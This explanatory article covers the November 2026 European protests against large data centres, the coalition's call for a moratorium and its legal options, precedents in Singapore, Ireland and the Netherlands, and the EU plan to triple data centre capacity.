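# The Stop Dirty Data Centres call for a moratorium and Europe's plans to expand AI computing

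## Data centres and the campaign of November 2026

On 6 and 7 November 2026, campaigners in cities across Europe protested against the construction of large data centres, which house the computers behind cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). They acted as Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of more than 100 environmental, digital rights and residents' groups, and demanded an immediate moratorium, or legally ordered pause, on new large projects. At the time, the European Union (EU) was negotiating the Cloud and AI Development Act, a law meant to help triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

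Residents had fought individual data centres well before November 2026, mostly over noise, water, land or electricity. That month, groups synchronised their action across Europe for the first time, according to Turki (2026) in *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*, a preview for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org.

### Servers, megawatts and the effect of AI

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Servers are computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere. Most of what people do on a phone or in an office, from sending e-mail to asking a chatbot a question, involves a server. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which pumps, fans or chillers carry away. Batteries and generators, usually diesel ones, supply electricity during power cuts.

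The industry measures a data centre's size by its power, the rate at which it uses electricity, rather than by its floor area. One megawatt (MW) is a million watts, about what 500 electric kettles draw when boiling at once. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Consumption is power multiplied by time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh), a year.

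Operators often quote the IT load, which is the power that the servers alone draw. The site as a whole takes more than this from the grid. Engineers express the difference as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total electricity use of the data centre ÷ electricity use of its computing equipment

With an IT load of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.3, a site draws 130 MW, of which 30 MW goes to cooling, electrical losses and lighting. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. An operator can lower PUE by evaporating water instead of running chillers, which saves electricity but draws on the local water supply. PUE also does not measure whether the servers are doing useful work. In this debate, newspapers and campaigners often give figures in megawatts without making clear whether they mean the IT load or the whole site.

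AI has pushed these numbers up. A conventional rack (a cabinet of servers) draws about 5 to 10 kilowatts. AI models run on graphics processors and similar chips, which carry out many calculations at once. A single chip can draw a kilowatt or more, and a full rack can draw over 100. Training a large model also requires thousands of these chips to exchange results continuously, which is easier when they are close together. Developers who once considered 20 MW a large site now plan for hundreds of megawatts. In Scotland, one developer has applied to build a 1 GW data centre at Chapelcross, according to Jones (2026), in *Communities and campaign groups plan Europe-wide action to stop “dirty” data centres*, a post for the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland. For comparison, the research firm BloombergNEF estimates the EU's total data centre capacity at around 9 GW of IT load, a figure Turki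 (2026) cites in *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*. AI is not the only reason for the growth, and the coalition's own launch statement attributes it to AI "in part".

A hyperscale data centre is a very large one, usually for one of the big cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The term has no universal threshold. The Netherlands, which restricted such sites nationally in 2022, set the line at more than ten hectares of land and an electricity connection of at least 70 MW. Colocation is a business model in which the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and customers bring their own servers. A data centre can be both, because a colocation company can build a very large site and rent all of it to a single cloud company.

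Two data centre campuses stand behind a fence on the site of a former gas plant in Mariendorf, in the south of Berlin. They have no eye-catching signs, and *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush* (Turki, 2026) reports that a passer-by had never known a data centre was there. The operators are NTT Data and Virtus, both foreign-based multinational colocation companies. Parts of the campuses are running and others are under construction. Once complete, they are to have a combined IT capacity of more than 100 MW, which Turki compares with the needs of tens of thousands of households.

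That comparison is, if anything, cautious. At full load, 100 MW of servers would use 876 GWh a year, not counting cooling. A German household uses roughly 3,000 kWh a year, so the servers would need as much electricity as nearly 300,000 homes. Data centres seldom run at full load, however. Max Schulze, director of the Dutch digital rights group Leitmotiv, told Turki that German data centres use only 35% of their capacity. If the servers in Mariendorf drew the same share of their maximum power, they would still need as much electricity as about 100,000 homes.

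### How local campaigns became a coalition

The coalition grew out of opposition that was already organised in several countries. In Britain, the environmental charity Global Action Plan was running a petition, *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres*, before the European campaign existed. The charity asked ministers to pause construction until they had set out how many data centres the country needs, what for and where. The European coalition later used almost the same slogan, and at its launch it quoted Oliver Hayes, the charity's head of campaigns, among others.

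In Ireland the opposition was strongest around Dublin and in neighbouring County Kildare. Hundreds of people came to a meeting in the Kildare town of Naas in early September 2026 to discuss a proposed data centre campus, as The Irish Times reported in *‘We just don’t want them’* (2026). Speakers cited noise problems in Clondalkin, a Dublin suburb with data centres, as a warning. A residents' group, Data Centre Awareness Kildare, joined the European campaign together with Friends of the Earth Ireland. Niamh Fitzgibbon of the Kildare group said it joined because each community tends to fight alone, although the same issues come up everywhere.

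Spanish campaigners brought a focus on water to the campaign. One slogan of the November protests, "Your cloud dries my river", is a translation of Tu Nube Seca Mi Río, the name of a Spanish collective that opposes data centres in dry regions. In Austria, residents of Kronstorf demonstrated against a Google data centre in August 2026, and their citizens' initiative also joined the campaign.

The coalition went public on 2 October 2026. In its launch statement, which Jones reproduced, it counted 42 groups in ten countries: Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Its coordinator, Owen Espley, described it as a way for communities in a "David v Goliath struggle against big tech" to combine their strength. The number of groups more than doubled within five weeks.

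The supporters who appear on the website of Stop Dirty Data Centres are an unusual mixture. They include An Taisce, an Irish heritage and conservation body, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels. There are also the Danish green youth movement, a Catalan water campaign, a permacomputing club from Barcelona (making do with less and longer-lasting hardware), an association of Spanish-speaking artists, an anarcho-syndicalist union branch from Alcalá de Henares, and residents from Epping Forest and Devon who object to particular sites. The motives given on the website are just as varied and include noise, lost green space, energy bills, surveillance, the mental health of young people, military uses of AI and the mining of minerals for chips.

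This breadth helps the campaign gather supporters but makes it harder to say what they want beyond a pause. Claire Godfrey of the Balanced Economy Project, a group concerned with corporate power, says a moratorium is not a rejection of digital infrastructure. Godfrey (2026) writes in *Stop Dirty Data Centres* that its purpose is to find out who owns, funds and profits from the infrastructure before more is built. Some organisers, including Schulze, go further and oppose building any more data centres. Schulze asks why anyone should add capacity while so much of it is unused. Others object to AI itself. In Amsterdam, protesters carried signs reading "We say No to AI!" and "Don't feed AI!".

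The campaign benefited from its timing, as the days of action fell in the same week as the US midterm elections, in which data centres had been a prominent issue. Euronews' *Protesters across Europe to call for freeze on energy-hungry data centres* (2026) presented the protests as the American backlash arriving in Europe. Caro Weber, spokesperson for the Berlin protest, made the same comparison and hoped for a movement as large as the one in the US.

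### The occupation in Amsterdam

The action that drew most attention took place on Friday 6 November at a building site on the Plimsollweg, in Amsterdam's western port area. Pure DC is building a €1 billion, 78 MW data centre campus there, and Microsoft has rented all of it. Critics say the project evades Dutch restrictions on hyperscale data centres because on paper it consists of three smaller ones (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*). Activists had already occupied and blockaded the site once, in June.

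Two groups were behind the November action. Fossielvrij NL, a climate campaign, had planned a demonstration about data centres' energy use. Geef Tegengas, which campaigns against fossil fuels, extractivism and militarisation, protests through disruption and wanted to get onto the site. Police stopped a group carrying tools for breaking in on the way to the designated demonstration area. They told the protesters to leave the tools behind, after which they could go on to the demonstration, according to a report by the German news agency dpa carried in InternetUA's *У Нідерландах затримали до 200 учасників протесту проти будівництва дата-центру Microsoft* (2026).

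Some protesters still got in by climbing the fence with ladders and cutting a hole in it, although the mayor had banned the action. A reporter for the Dutch news agency ANP saw riot police use batons and pepper spray against about thirty people who remained outside, as Dagblad010 reported in *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). Those inside climbed the scaffolding and a crane, hung up a banner against the data centre and AI, and sprayed slogans on the concrete foundations. Nobody was working on the site that day.

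In the afternoon, riot police with shields moved in and ordered everyone to leave. Some people left. Police arrested the rest on suspicion of trespass and took them to a cell complex in three city buses, while around fifty Fossielvrij supporters stood outside the fence (Hart van Nederland, *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft*, 2026).

On Friday evening police estimated that they had arrested 150 to 200 protesters, a figure that ANP distributed and Nieuws.nl published in *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum* (2026). International reports of "up to 200" arrests, which continued for days, came from this estimate. On Saturday a police spokesperson gave the exact figure as 218 and said that all had been released, one after a night in a cell. By then police were also reporting vandalism and said protesters had probably stolen goods from the site.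 The data centre was filing a complaint for trespass, damage and burglary, according to Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026).

In its reply to the public broadcaster NOS, Microsoft acknowledged that the project stirs strong emotions and said that it respects peaceful protest but does not condone breaking the law or endangering people. In the remarks quoted by the press, the company did not address the electricity use or the alleged evasion of the hyperscale rules.

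Reporters disagreed about what the occupation was for. Gore-Langton described the occupiers as pro-Palestinian activists, noted that Microsoft has acknowledged selling software to the Israeli military, and wrote that other groups had turned up at an action that Geef Tegengas organised. Turki presented it as a protest against data centres. Both descriptions fit, since the crowd chanted "Free, free Palestine" and carried placards about transparency and AI. Geef Tegengas, and a coalition that counts military use among its grievances, treat the two causes as parts of one complaint. A resident worried about the electricity grid may well see them as separate.

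Geef Tegengas says that the Amsterdam site will use as much electricity as all the city's households together, while Gore-Langton, citing the newspaper NRC, says it will use as much as the whole of Amsterdam. A constant draw of 78 MW amounts to about 680 GWh a year, or some 1,400 kWh for each of the city's roughly half a million households. A city flat typically uses a little more than that, so the claim about households is somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude. The claim about the whole city, which includes offices, shops and industry, is not plausible.

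### Dublin, Berlin and other cities

The largest documented protest was a march through central Dublin on Saturday 7 November, which started at Parnell Square. The Irish Times, in *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026), called it the first national protest against data centres in the city and reported energy bills and a lack of transparency as recurring themes. Politicians and community groups from around the country took part, and the organiser put attendance at about 2,000. The Westmeath Examiner's *March in Dublin to demand immediate moratorium on new data centres* (2026) is presented as a statement by Friends of the Earth Ireland, and Conlon's news report, *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres* (2026), gives the same figure in nearly the same words, so the two are best treated as a single count from the organiser rather than the police.

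Rosi Leonard, who leads the data centre campaign at Friends of the Earth Ireland, told the government to "put people before Big Tech". The organisation wanted a halt to new data centres, firm limits on the expansion of existing ones and an independent assessment of the risks to energy and water systems. Ireland is a natural place for such a march because data centres already use almost a quarter of its electricity.

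A much smaller protest took place in Berlin on Friday afternoon, when a group of activists stood outside the Mariendorf campuses with handwritten signs and a banner reading "Data centers? No thank you!". The organisers believed it was the city's first protest against data centres and AI. They had chosen the date because the data centre was due to hold an open house that day, but the operator cancelled it for security reasons, according to Weber, a member of the radical left network Interventionistische Linke. Weber was mainly concerned about control, because people living near a colocation site cannot find out what its customers run there. Weber wondered whether it might be deepfakes, disinformation or automated weapons.

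The next day more than 130 people attended a conference in Berlin called "Connect the resistance – stop data centers!". The environmental group Grüne Liga and the initiative Nodes of Resistance had organised it for people from all over Germany who oppose data centre projects. People who work through local council meetings exchanged experiences with groups that use blockades and sabotage. But Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki at the event that Europe does need data centres to keep its sovereignty, meaning its ability to run essential computing without depending on others, though it should first work out what it wants to use AI for.

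People also protested in London and Vienna on the Friday. Czinkóczi (2026) reported in *Írországban és Finnországban is tüntettek az adatközpontok elszaporodása ellen*, an article for the Hungarian news site 444, that people in Finland also protested, worried about water pollution and noise. In Oxfordshire, the Balanced Economy Project used the occasion to urge councillors to reject a £900 million technology district with data centres on protected Green Belt land at Frieze Farm. Scottish groups scheduled their march in Edinburgh for 14 November, a week after everyone else.

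### Counting the protests

Estimates of the campaign's size vary by a factor of about eight, depending on the source and date. On the eve of the protests, *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported almost 100 protests in 16 countries. Dpa counted 15 countries, as did Turki on 6 November, who also reported around 100 member groups. Four days later, in a report on the weekend, Turki described the Amsterdam occupation as one of a dozen actions in European cities.

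These figures probably measure different things. The coalition invited any group to register an event through an online form, and at the launch it announced book launches, public talks and cycle rides as well as demonstrations. An appeal to a planning committee, like the one in Oxfordshire, may also have counted. Such a list can reach a hundred entries while reporters find a dozen street protests to cover. The higher figure also counts planned events, some of which may not have taken place.

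There is less information about turnout. The 2,000 marchers in Dublin, the few hundred people in Amsterdam and those at the two Berlin events total roughly 2,500, about four fifths of them in Ireland. That total excludes the crowds in London, Vienna and Finland.

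## What the moratorium would freeze and who could order it

On its website, the Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition demands an "immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe". It calls on elected leaders at local, national and European level to "pause data centre construction until we, the people, have democratically decided what is needed" for AI and data centres to serve people and the planet. Its reason is that the AI building boom takes "a toll that we can no longer afford". Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland used almost the same words about Irish communities in the launch statement of 2 October.

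The campaign's call for a moratorium has no draft law behind it. This is common for campaigns, and probably unavoidable when members as different as a heritage body and an anarcho-syndicalist union branch have to agree. A minister or mayor who wanted to comply would therefore have to decide which data centres count as large, at what stage to stop a project, how long the pause should last, and what would end it.

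### Pauses, bans, grid limits and conditions

Turki explained before the protests that authorities ordering a moratorium can stop issuing permits to build or operate data centres, either for a set period or until certain conditions are met. The coalition is calling for a moratorium with a condition but no end date.

A ban has no built-in end. The town of Groton, Connecticut, used both a moratorium and a ban, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide to policy options for American communities and lawmakers. Groton first adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet (about 460 square metres) and later banned only those above 12,500 square feet (about 1,160 square metres).

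A halt to grid connections stops the electricity network from taking on new data centres as customers. Developers can still apply for planning permission and can still build if the law lets them generate their own power. Data centres that already have a connection contract can still increase their consumption up to the agreed limit.

Stricter permit conditions still allow any project that meets them, but conditions that no developer can meet have the same effect as a moratorium. WeMove Europe's petition *Run EU data centres on 100% renewables!* (2026) calls for new data centres to meet their demand entirely from new, local and additional renewable energy, and for companies to disclose energy use and emissions for each site. "Additional" means that the wind or solar farm would not have existed without the data centre. The petition also opposes any new data centres until they are compatible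 with Europe's climate goals, which in practice comes close to a moratorium.

### What the wording leaves open

The coalition sets no size threshold for a "large" data centre. The Dutch hyperscale rules start at 70 megawatts (MW), while Ireland's 2025 grid connection policy exempts only data centres below 1 megavolt-ampere (MVA), which is roughly 1 MW. A European moratorium with the Irish threshold would cover many ordinary commercial data centres, most of which the Dutch threshold would exempt.

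Any threshold also gives developers a reason to split projects, as critics accuse Pure DC of doing in Amsterdam. The Irish regulator declared splitting unacceptable and tried to prevent it by measuring the whole data centre instead of each connection.

Some of the campaign's texts define the target by purpose instead. The coalition's website switches between "large data centres" and "AI data centres", and Global Action Plan asks in its British petition for a halt to new AI data centres only. A moratorium defined by purpose would be harder to enforce than a size limit, because the same servers can run a company's payroll one year and an AI model the next, and a colocation operator does not necessarily know what its customers compute.

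The texts also differ on which stage to freeze. "Pause data centre construction", read literally, would stop work on existing building sites. In July 2026, four campaigners made a narrower proposal in *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026). They proposed pausing the construction of new large-scale data centres and asked for answers before governments approve more of them. Under that wording, a developer that already had permission could arguably finish building. Two of the four, Michelle Thorne and Rosi Leonard, later helped organise the November campaign.

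Accounts of the moratorium differ most on what would end it. The launch statement that Jones reproduced calls for moratoria until the environmental, democratic and social impacts have been "properly scrutinised", a condition that a thorough study might satisfy. Under the version on the website, ending the pause requires a democratic decision, so a study would not be enough. After the protests, Turki described the aim as a democratic framework for deciding which projects are needed and how they should proceed, which suggests a standing procedure rather than a single vote.

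Thorne and colleagues' test applies to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission would have to show how much additional capacity Europe needs, who would benefit, how projects would avoid environmental harm, and how the expansion fits with binding climate commitments. It would also have to show how data centres would support new renewable generation instead of competing for existing supplies, and how households would avoid higher costs.

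Global Action Plan's test is the easiest to check, because anyone could see whether the British government had published the required framework. The framework would have to set out how many data centres the government wants and for what purpose, how other sectors would keep their access to clean power and water, what cumulative emissions and other harm are acceptable, and how operators must report their consumption. But the government could set very high numbers in the framework and still meet the test, which would allow building to resume immediately.

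The European Parliament and the ministers of 27 elected governments were negotiating the Cloud and AI Development Act when the protests took place, and the Commission could present their vote as the "democratically decided" outcome that the coalition wants. Campaigners would answer that no parliament can decide properly while operators keep data about individual sites confidential. That is a reasonable answer, but it concerns how well informed the decision-makers are rather than who they are.

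### Four hard cases

The Amsterdam site is half-built and already has a tenant. A literal pause on construction would stop it, as the activists who occupied it wanted, while a pause only on new approvals would let Pure DC finish. Stopping a project with a valid permit is legally the most expensive option, because European human rights law protects property and a government that withdraws a permit will often owe compensation. Compensation for a €1 billion development could be large. The major precedents mostly spared projects that already had permissions or connections.

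Extensions are just as difficult, because the industry often builds in phases, as at Mariendorf in Berlin. If a pause covers only new sites, operators can keep adding halls to old ones. The proposed US federal moratorium would therefore apply to "updates" as well as new construction, according to the AI Now Institute. Even a strict rule on extensions would not stop an operator from replacing conventional racks with AI racks, which can multiply the power used in a room without any construction, as long as the cooling and the grid connection suffice.

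JUPITER, a public supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, uses the same kind of chips as commercial AI data centres. Scientists use it for climate simulations and for training AI models. It draws less than 20 MW, so it would be exempt under the Dutch threshold but not the Irish one. Because it is public, the coalition's complaints about private greed and big tech lobbying hardly apply to it, but those about electricity and water do, on a modest scale.

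The moratorium would probably cover AI gigafactories, the very large AI computing sites that the EU wants to help fund, whichever definition it used. The Commission has described gigafactories as holding around 100,000 advanced chips each. At a kilowatt or more per chip, each site would draw over 100 MW before cooling. Public funding might not satisfy the campaigners, since Thorne and colleagues write that repeating the American model "with a European stamp is not enough" and would harm communities. The coalition's main text does not exempt public projects.

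### Who could order a pause

Local councils can act fastest. In much of Europe they draw up land-use plans and decide on building permits. A German council that has resolved to rewrite a local plan can freeze development in the area for two years, and can then extend the freeze. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centres in July 2019 for about a year, until they adopted rules on where the industry could grow.

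English councils have less freedom to impose a moratorium because they must judge each application on its merits under planning policy. If a council refuses permission or misses the deadline for a decision, the developer can appeal to the government's planning inspectors. Global Action Plan asks councillors to pledge not to accept data centre development in their area. A councillor who signs and later votes on an application may be accused of prejudging it.

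National governments can change planning law, or use existing powers to override local plans, as the Dutch government did in 2022. They can also act through the grid. Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), can direct the network operators under Section 34 of the Electricity Regulation Act of 1999. CRU's *Electricity & Gas* mentions this power in connection with large electricity users. EU law normally entitles customers to a grid connection, but operators may refuse for lack of capacity if they give reasons. A connection halt therefore requires an actual shortage of grid capacity, and objections to surveillance or chatbots would not be enough to justify one.

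The EU is in the weakest position to order a pause. It issues no building permits, so it would have to pass a law. Under Article 192(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), environmental measures require a unanimous vote of the member states in the Council if they affect town and country planning or land use, or significantly affect a country's choice of energy sources. The European Parliament is only consulted. A single government could therefore block a moratorium proposed on this legal basis. France has announced 63 data centres, according to Thorne and colleagues, and has little reason to agree.

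Lawyers could look for another legal basis, such as the EU's power to pass laws for its internal market, which requires only a qualified majority (55% of member states representing 65% of the population). But the EU's Court of Justice examines a law's main aim and content, and a measure meant chiefly to stop construction for the sake of the environment would be hard to present as one that helps the market work. The Commission and the member states could more easily attach conditions to EU subsidies or withhold them.

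From the late 1990s until 2004, the EU had a moratorium on new genetically modified crops without passing a law, because a group of governments refused to let authorisations pass. They could block the crops because each one needed approval at EU level. Data centres need no such approval, so governments have nothing comparable to withhold. An "immediate" European moratorium is therefore unrealistic, but a council or national minister with the right powers could order a local or national one within weeks.

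### Singapore and the move to Johor

Singapore's pause lasted from 2019 to 2022 and began without a law. The government told the industry about a "temporary pause" in growth and started a review, according to EDB, the state's economic development agency. The agencies involved, including JTC, the state's industrial landlord, confirmed the pause publicly only at the end of 2020, in a joint statement to a newspaper that DCD's *After the moratorium* calls terse. A government that controls most industrial land can stop an industry by declining to provide sites, which few European governments could do.

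The pause officially ended in January 2022, and a competition replaced it. Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022) reports that the terms proposed for the first round limited each data centre to between 10 and 30 MW and required a PUE of 1.3 or lower. Four operators received a total of 80 MW in 2023. In August 2026 Singapore allocated another 200 MW to four operators. *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reports that these operators beat more than 16 other proposals and promised to draw over half of the power for the new capacity from green sources. Singapore awarded 280 MW through these competitions in the seven years after the pause began, less than a third of what one developer wants to build at Chapelcross in Scotland.

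A member of parliament asked whether the country had learned anything during the three-year pause. In its reply, the communications ministry (MCI, 2024) named no specific technical breakthrough. It mentioned long consultations with industry, promises by the winning operators to use liquid cooling, and a new standard that lets data centres in tropical climates run at higher temperatures and so use less energy for cooling. The government used the pause to write better rules, which is roughly what the European coalition asks for.

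Much of the construction went elsewhere, mainly to the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait. Johor gained US$35 billion from the pause, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba all invested there. Johor had around 897 MW of installed capacity in May 2026, according to a figure from the rating agency Moody's in Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*. The projects in its pipeline would bring it to 7,000 MW, 25 times what Singapore awarded through its competitions.

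The pause explains only part of this. Johor also had more land, available power and tax incentives, and the AI boom took off after Singapore had reopened. Singapore's continuing restrictions contribute too. Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch expected much of the demand left over from the August 2026 allocation to move to Johor as well. Still, it is clear enough that growth shifted from Singapore to Johor, and the problems moved with it. In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of data centre that use extreme amounts of water, up to 50 million litres a day, and residents of the south of the state later held the country's first protests against a data centre complex.

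### The halt around Dublin

Ireland's regulator, the CRU, wrote in June 2021 that it did not consider a moratorium appropriate. In November 2021 it directed the network operators to offer data centres a connection only where this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The operators had to consider whether the site was in a congested part of the grid, whether the data centre could generate or store enough power on site, and whether it could cut its consumption on request. *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the result as a de facto moratorium. It had no end date and in practice lasted about four years, mainly around Dublin.

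The CRU ended Ireland's moratorium on new power links to data centres in December 2025 by publishing conditions that developers could plan for. Data centres with a connection above 10 MVA must provide enough generation or storage on site or nearby to cover their full demand, and must supply power to the national grid when needed, according to Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*. Within six years of connection, they must also match 80% of their annual consumption with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

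Electricity use by Irish data centres kept growing during the halt as sites that already had contracts filled up. It rose 10% in 2025, according to official statistics in The Irish Times' *Data centres account for almost one quarter of Irish electricity usage* (2026), although the restrictions applied for nearly the whole year. Growth would presumably have been faster without the halt, but the increase suggests that a pause on new connections may not quickly reduce electricity use.

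Investors did react, and in July 2026, months after the reopening, The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) attributed the change in the Irish market to the availability of power and grid access. Environmentalists were also unhappy with the new policy, because it allows data centres to rely on fossil fuels. Three groups challenged it in the High Court, which began hearing the case in mid-November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026).

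### The Dutch and American pauses

The Dutch pause of 2022 comes closest to the kind of national moratorium the coalition wants, but it was much narrower. Meta's plan for a huge data centre in the town of Zeewolde had caused a political row. On 16 February the housing and planning minister, Hugo de Jonge, barred municipalities from allowing new hyperscale data centres for nine months while the government prepared lasting rules. The order exempted two areas in the north where such sites already stood. Meta suspended the Zeewolde project in March and later abandoned it.

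Permanent restrictions followed, with the northern exemptions still in place. The pause had a deadline, a size threshold and a stated purpose, and it ended in legislation, as its designers intended. It did not slow smaller data centres, so it matters whether the Amsterdam campus counts as one site or three.

In the United States, local moratoria are far more common. They are usually short and give a council time to change its zoning code. Coweta County in Georgia adopted a 180-day moratorium, and Prince George's County in Maryland paused new development for six months in September 2025. The AI Now Institute recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to learn about the issue and take part. By June 2026 North Carolina alone had at least 20 local moratoria, according to a campaigner quoted in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*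 (2026). The utility AEP Ohio also accepted no new data centres on its network until July 2025.

It is hard to say how much these pauses achieved. Turki presents the American experience as proof that moratoria work, citing an estimate by the research project Data Center Watch that local groups have blocked or delayed projects worth over $300 billion since the start of 2025. But that figure covers all local opposition, including lawsuits and ordinary refusals, and combines delayed projects with blocked ones. Some projects also moved elsewhere. After one met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, the developer moved it across the state line to Mississippi, where the AI Now Institute notes that it affects people who breathe the same air as Memphis residents.

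This is one reason American campaigners want moratoria to cover larger areas. In June 2026 a bill to pause data centres in New York State was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026). At the federal level, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop new construction and updates until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. More than 520 organisations backed a national halt to "approval and construction" in a letter to Congress that June. The European coalition does not specify whether its moratorium would cover both.

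### The argument in four premises

The coalition has published a list of grievances and a demand, without spelling out how one leads to the other. The following is a reconstruction, based on its website and on the essay by Thorne and colleagues:

1. The environmental costs of large data centres are large. They include electricity use, emissions from fossil fuels and the consumption of water.
2. The social costs are large. They include higher energy bills, delayed housing, noise and the loss of green space, in return for few jobs.
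3. Present procedures do not weigh these costs properly, because operators withhold information, companies lobby governments and fast-track rules leave the public little say.
4. A pause would do more good than harm.

Therefore, governments should order a pause until better procedures have produced a decision.

The claims about costs would not justify a pause by themselves, because projects with large costs, such as motorways and hospitals, can still be worth building. Campaigners need the claim about procedures to explain why authorities should stop a whole category of projects instead of refusing the bad ones individually. If councils had full information and enough time, case-by-case decisions might be enough.

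The case for a pause depends on whether it would do more good than harm compared with the alternatives as well as with doing nothing. Strict conditions, such as those Ireland introduced in 2025, might deliver much of the benefit without stopping every project. A pause could also push construction to places with dirtier electricity or weaker rules, and critics may cite Johor as an example. In the coalition's favour, a developer can resume a paused project later, whereas a finished data centre will use electricity for decades. The website's phrase "irreparable harms" refers to this asymmetry. The argument is stronger for a nine-month pause than for one without an end date, because investors are less likely to keep waiting through a longer pause.

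Some of the coalition's members have reasons that do not fit this argument. Those who object to AI itself, or to its use in war and surveillance, would still object if every data centre ran on wind power and had gone through an exemplary planning process. Their objections support a permanent ban on certain uses of computing, and these members would have little reason to welcome the end of a moratorium.

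## The EU plan to triple capacity and the Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU began planning a large expansion of its data centres two years before the Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition called for a pause. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. According to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, Draghi expected computing and AI to drive long-term growth and recommended an EU cloud and AI development act.

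### Where the target comes from

In its AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025, the Commission announced the goal of tripling EU data centre capacity within five to seven years. It then held a public consultation, which drew 436 responses. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, also asked for a law, but mainly because they worried about dependence on foreign cloud companies. The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026.

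The European Commission gives two deadlines for tripling capacity. In the memorandum introducing its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), it aims to triple capacity in the "next five-to-seven years", which would be 2031 to 2033 counting from June 2026. In the financial statement attached to the same proposal, it wants at least three times the current capacity by 2030. The target is not binding in either document, because the proposal's articles on data centres contain no capacity figure.

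The Act could add very little capacity by 2030. Most of it would not apply until a year after it enters into force. If Parliament and the Council adopted it in mid-2027, a developer could apply under the new rules in mid-2028 and have permits by mid-2029. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so the developer's would open in 2031. Nearly all data centres that open before then will have gone through current permitting procedures.

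### How large the shortage is

The EU was expected to have 12.4 GW of data centre capacity in 2025, almost 3 GW less than customers wanted, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The figure comes from a study, led by the consultancy Technopolis, that counted known commercial and hyperscale sites but left out the data centres that companies run for themselves. BloombergNEF's estimate is lower, at around 9 GW of IT load. The two estimates would be close if the Commission's figure included power for cooling and other overheads, but the Commission does not make clear whether it does.

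Tripling capacity means adding 18 GW if the baseline is 9 GW, or almost 25 GW if it is 12.4 GW. Over seven years, that is between 2.6 and 3.5 GW a year. The Commission expected customers in Europe, including the United Kingdom, to take up a record 854 MW of new capacity in 2025. The comparison is rough because that number probably covers mainly colocation, but the EU would have to build several times faster than it does now.

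Today's shortage of 3 GW explains only a small part of an expansion of 18 to 25 GW. The rest depends on forecasts of demand. The Commission cites models in which data centres' energy use grows by 13% a year between 2023 and 2030. At that rate, energy use would take nine years to triple, whereas tripling in five years requires growth of almost 25% a year. Capacity could grow faster than energy use if servers became more efficient or stood idle more often, but the forecast does not obviously support tripling capacity in five years.

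There is better evidence that space is scarce now. The vacancy rate in Europe's main data centre markets has fallen to a record low of 7.4%, and asking prices for small colocation leases have risen 51% since 2022. These figures are compatible with Max Schulze's point that German data centres leave most of their capacity unused, because a hall counts as fully let even if the customer leaves most of its servers idle. The Commission accepts that some capacity is idle, since the Act would set up a federation through which public bodies can share their capacity. But it has not shown how much new construction could be avoided by using existing servers better.

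The EU's capacity is also unevenly spread, with 65% of it in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland, mostly around Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin. The Commission wants more data centres elsewhere, partly because the grids around these cities are full and distance delays the exchange of data. It cites the halts in Dublin and Amsterdam as symptoms of the problem, and reports that the one in Dublin stalled planned investments of €8 billion to €10 billion.

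The European Commission compared three ways to deal with the shortage by increasing capacity: closer cooperation between governments and industry, faster procedures run by member states, and faster procedures run by the EU. It chose the second and added EU funding for more sustainable technology. In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that expansion will use more resources but expects efficient technology to reduce the industry's carbon footprint. It also warns in the full assessment that expansion without energy planning could crowd out the electrification of other sectors and provoke more public opposition.

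### AI factories and gigafactories

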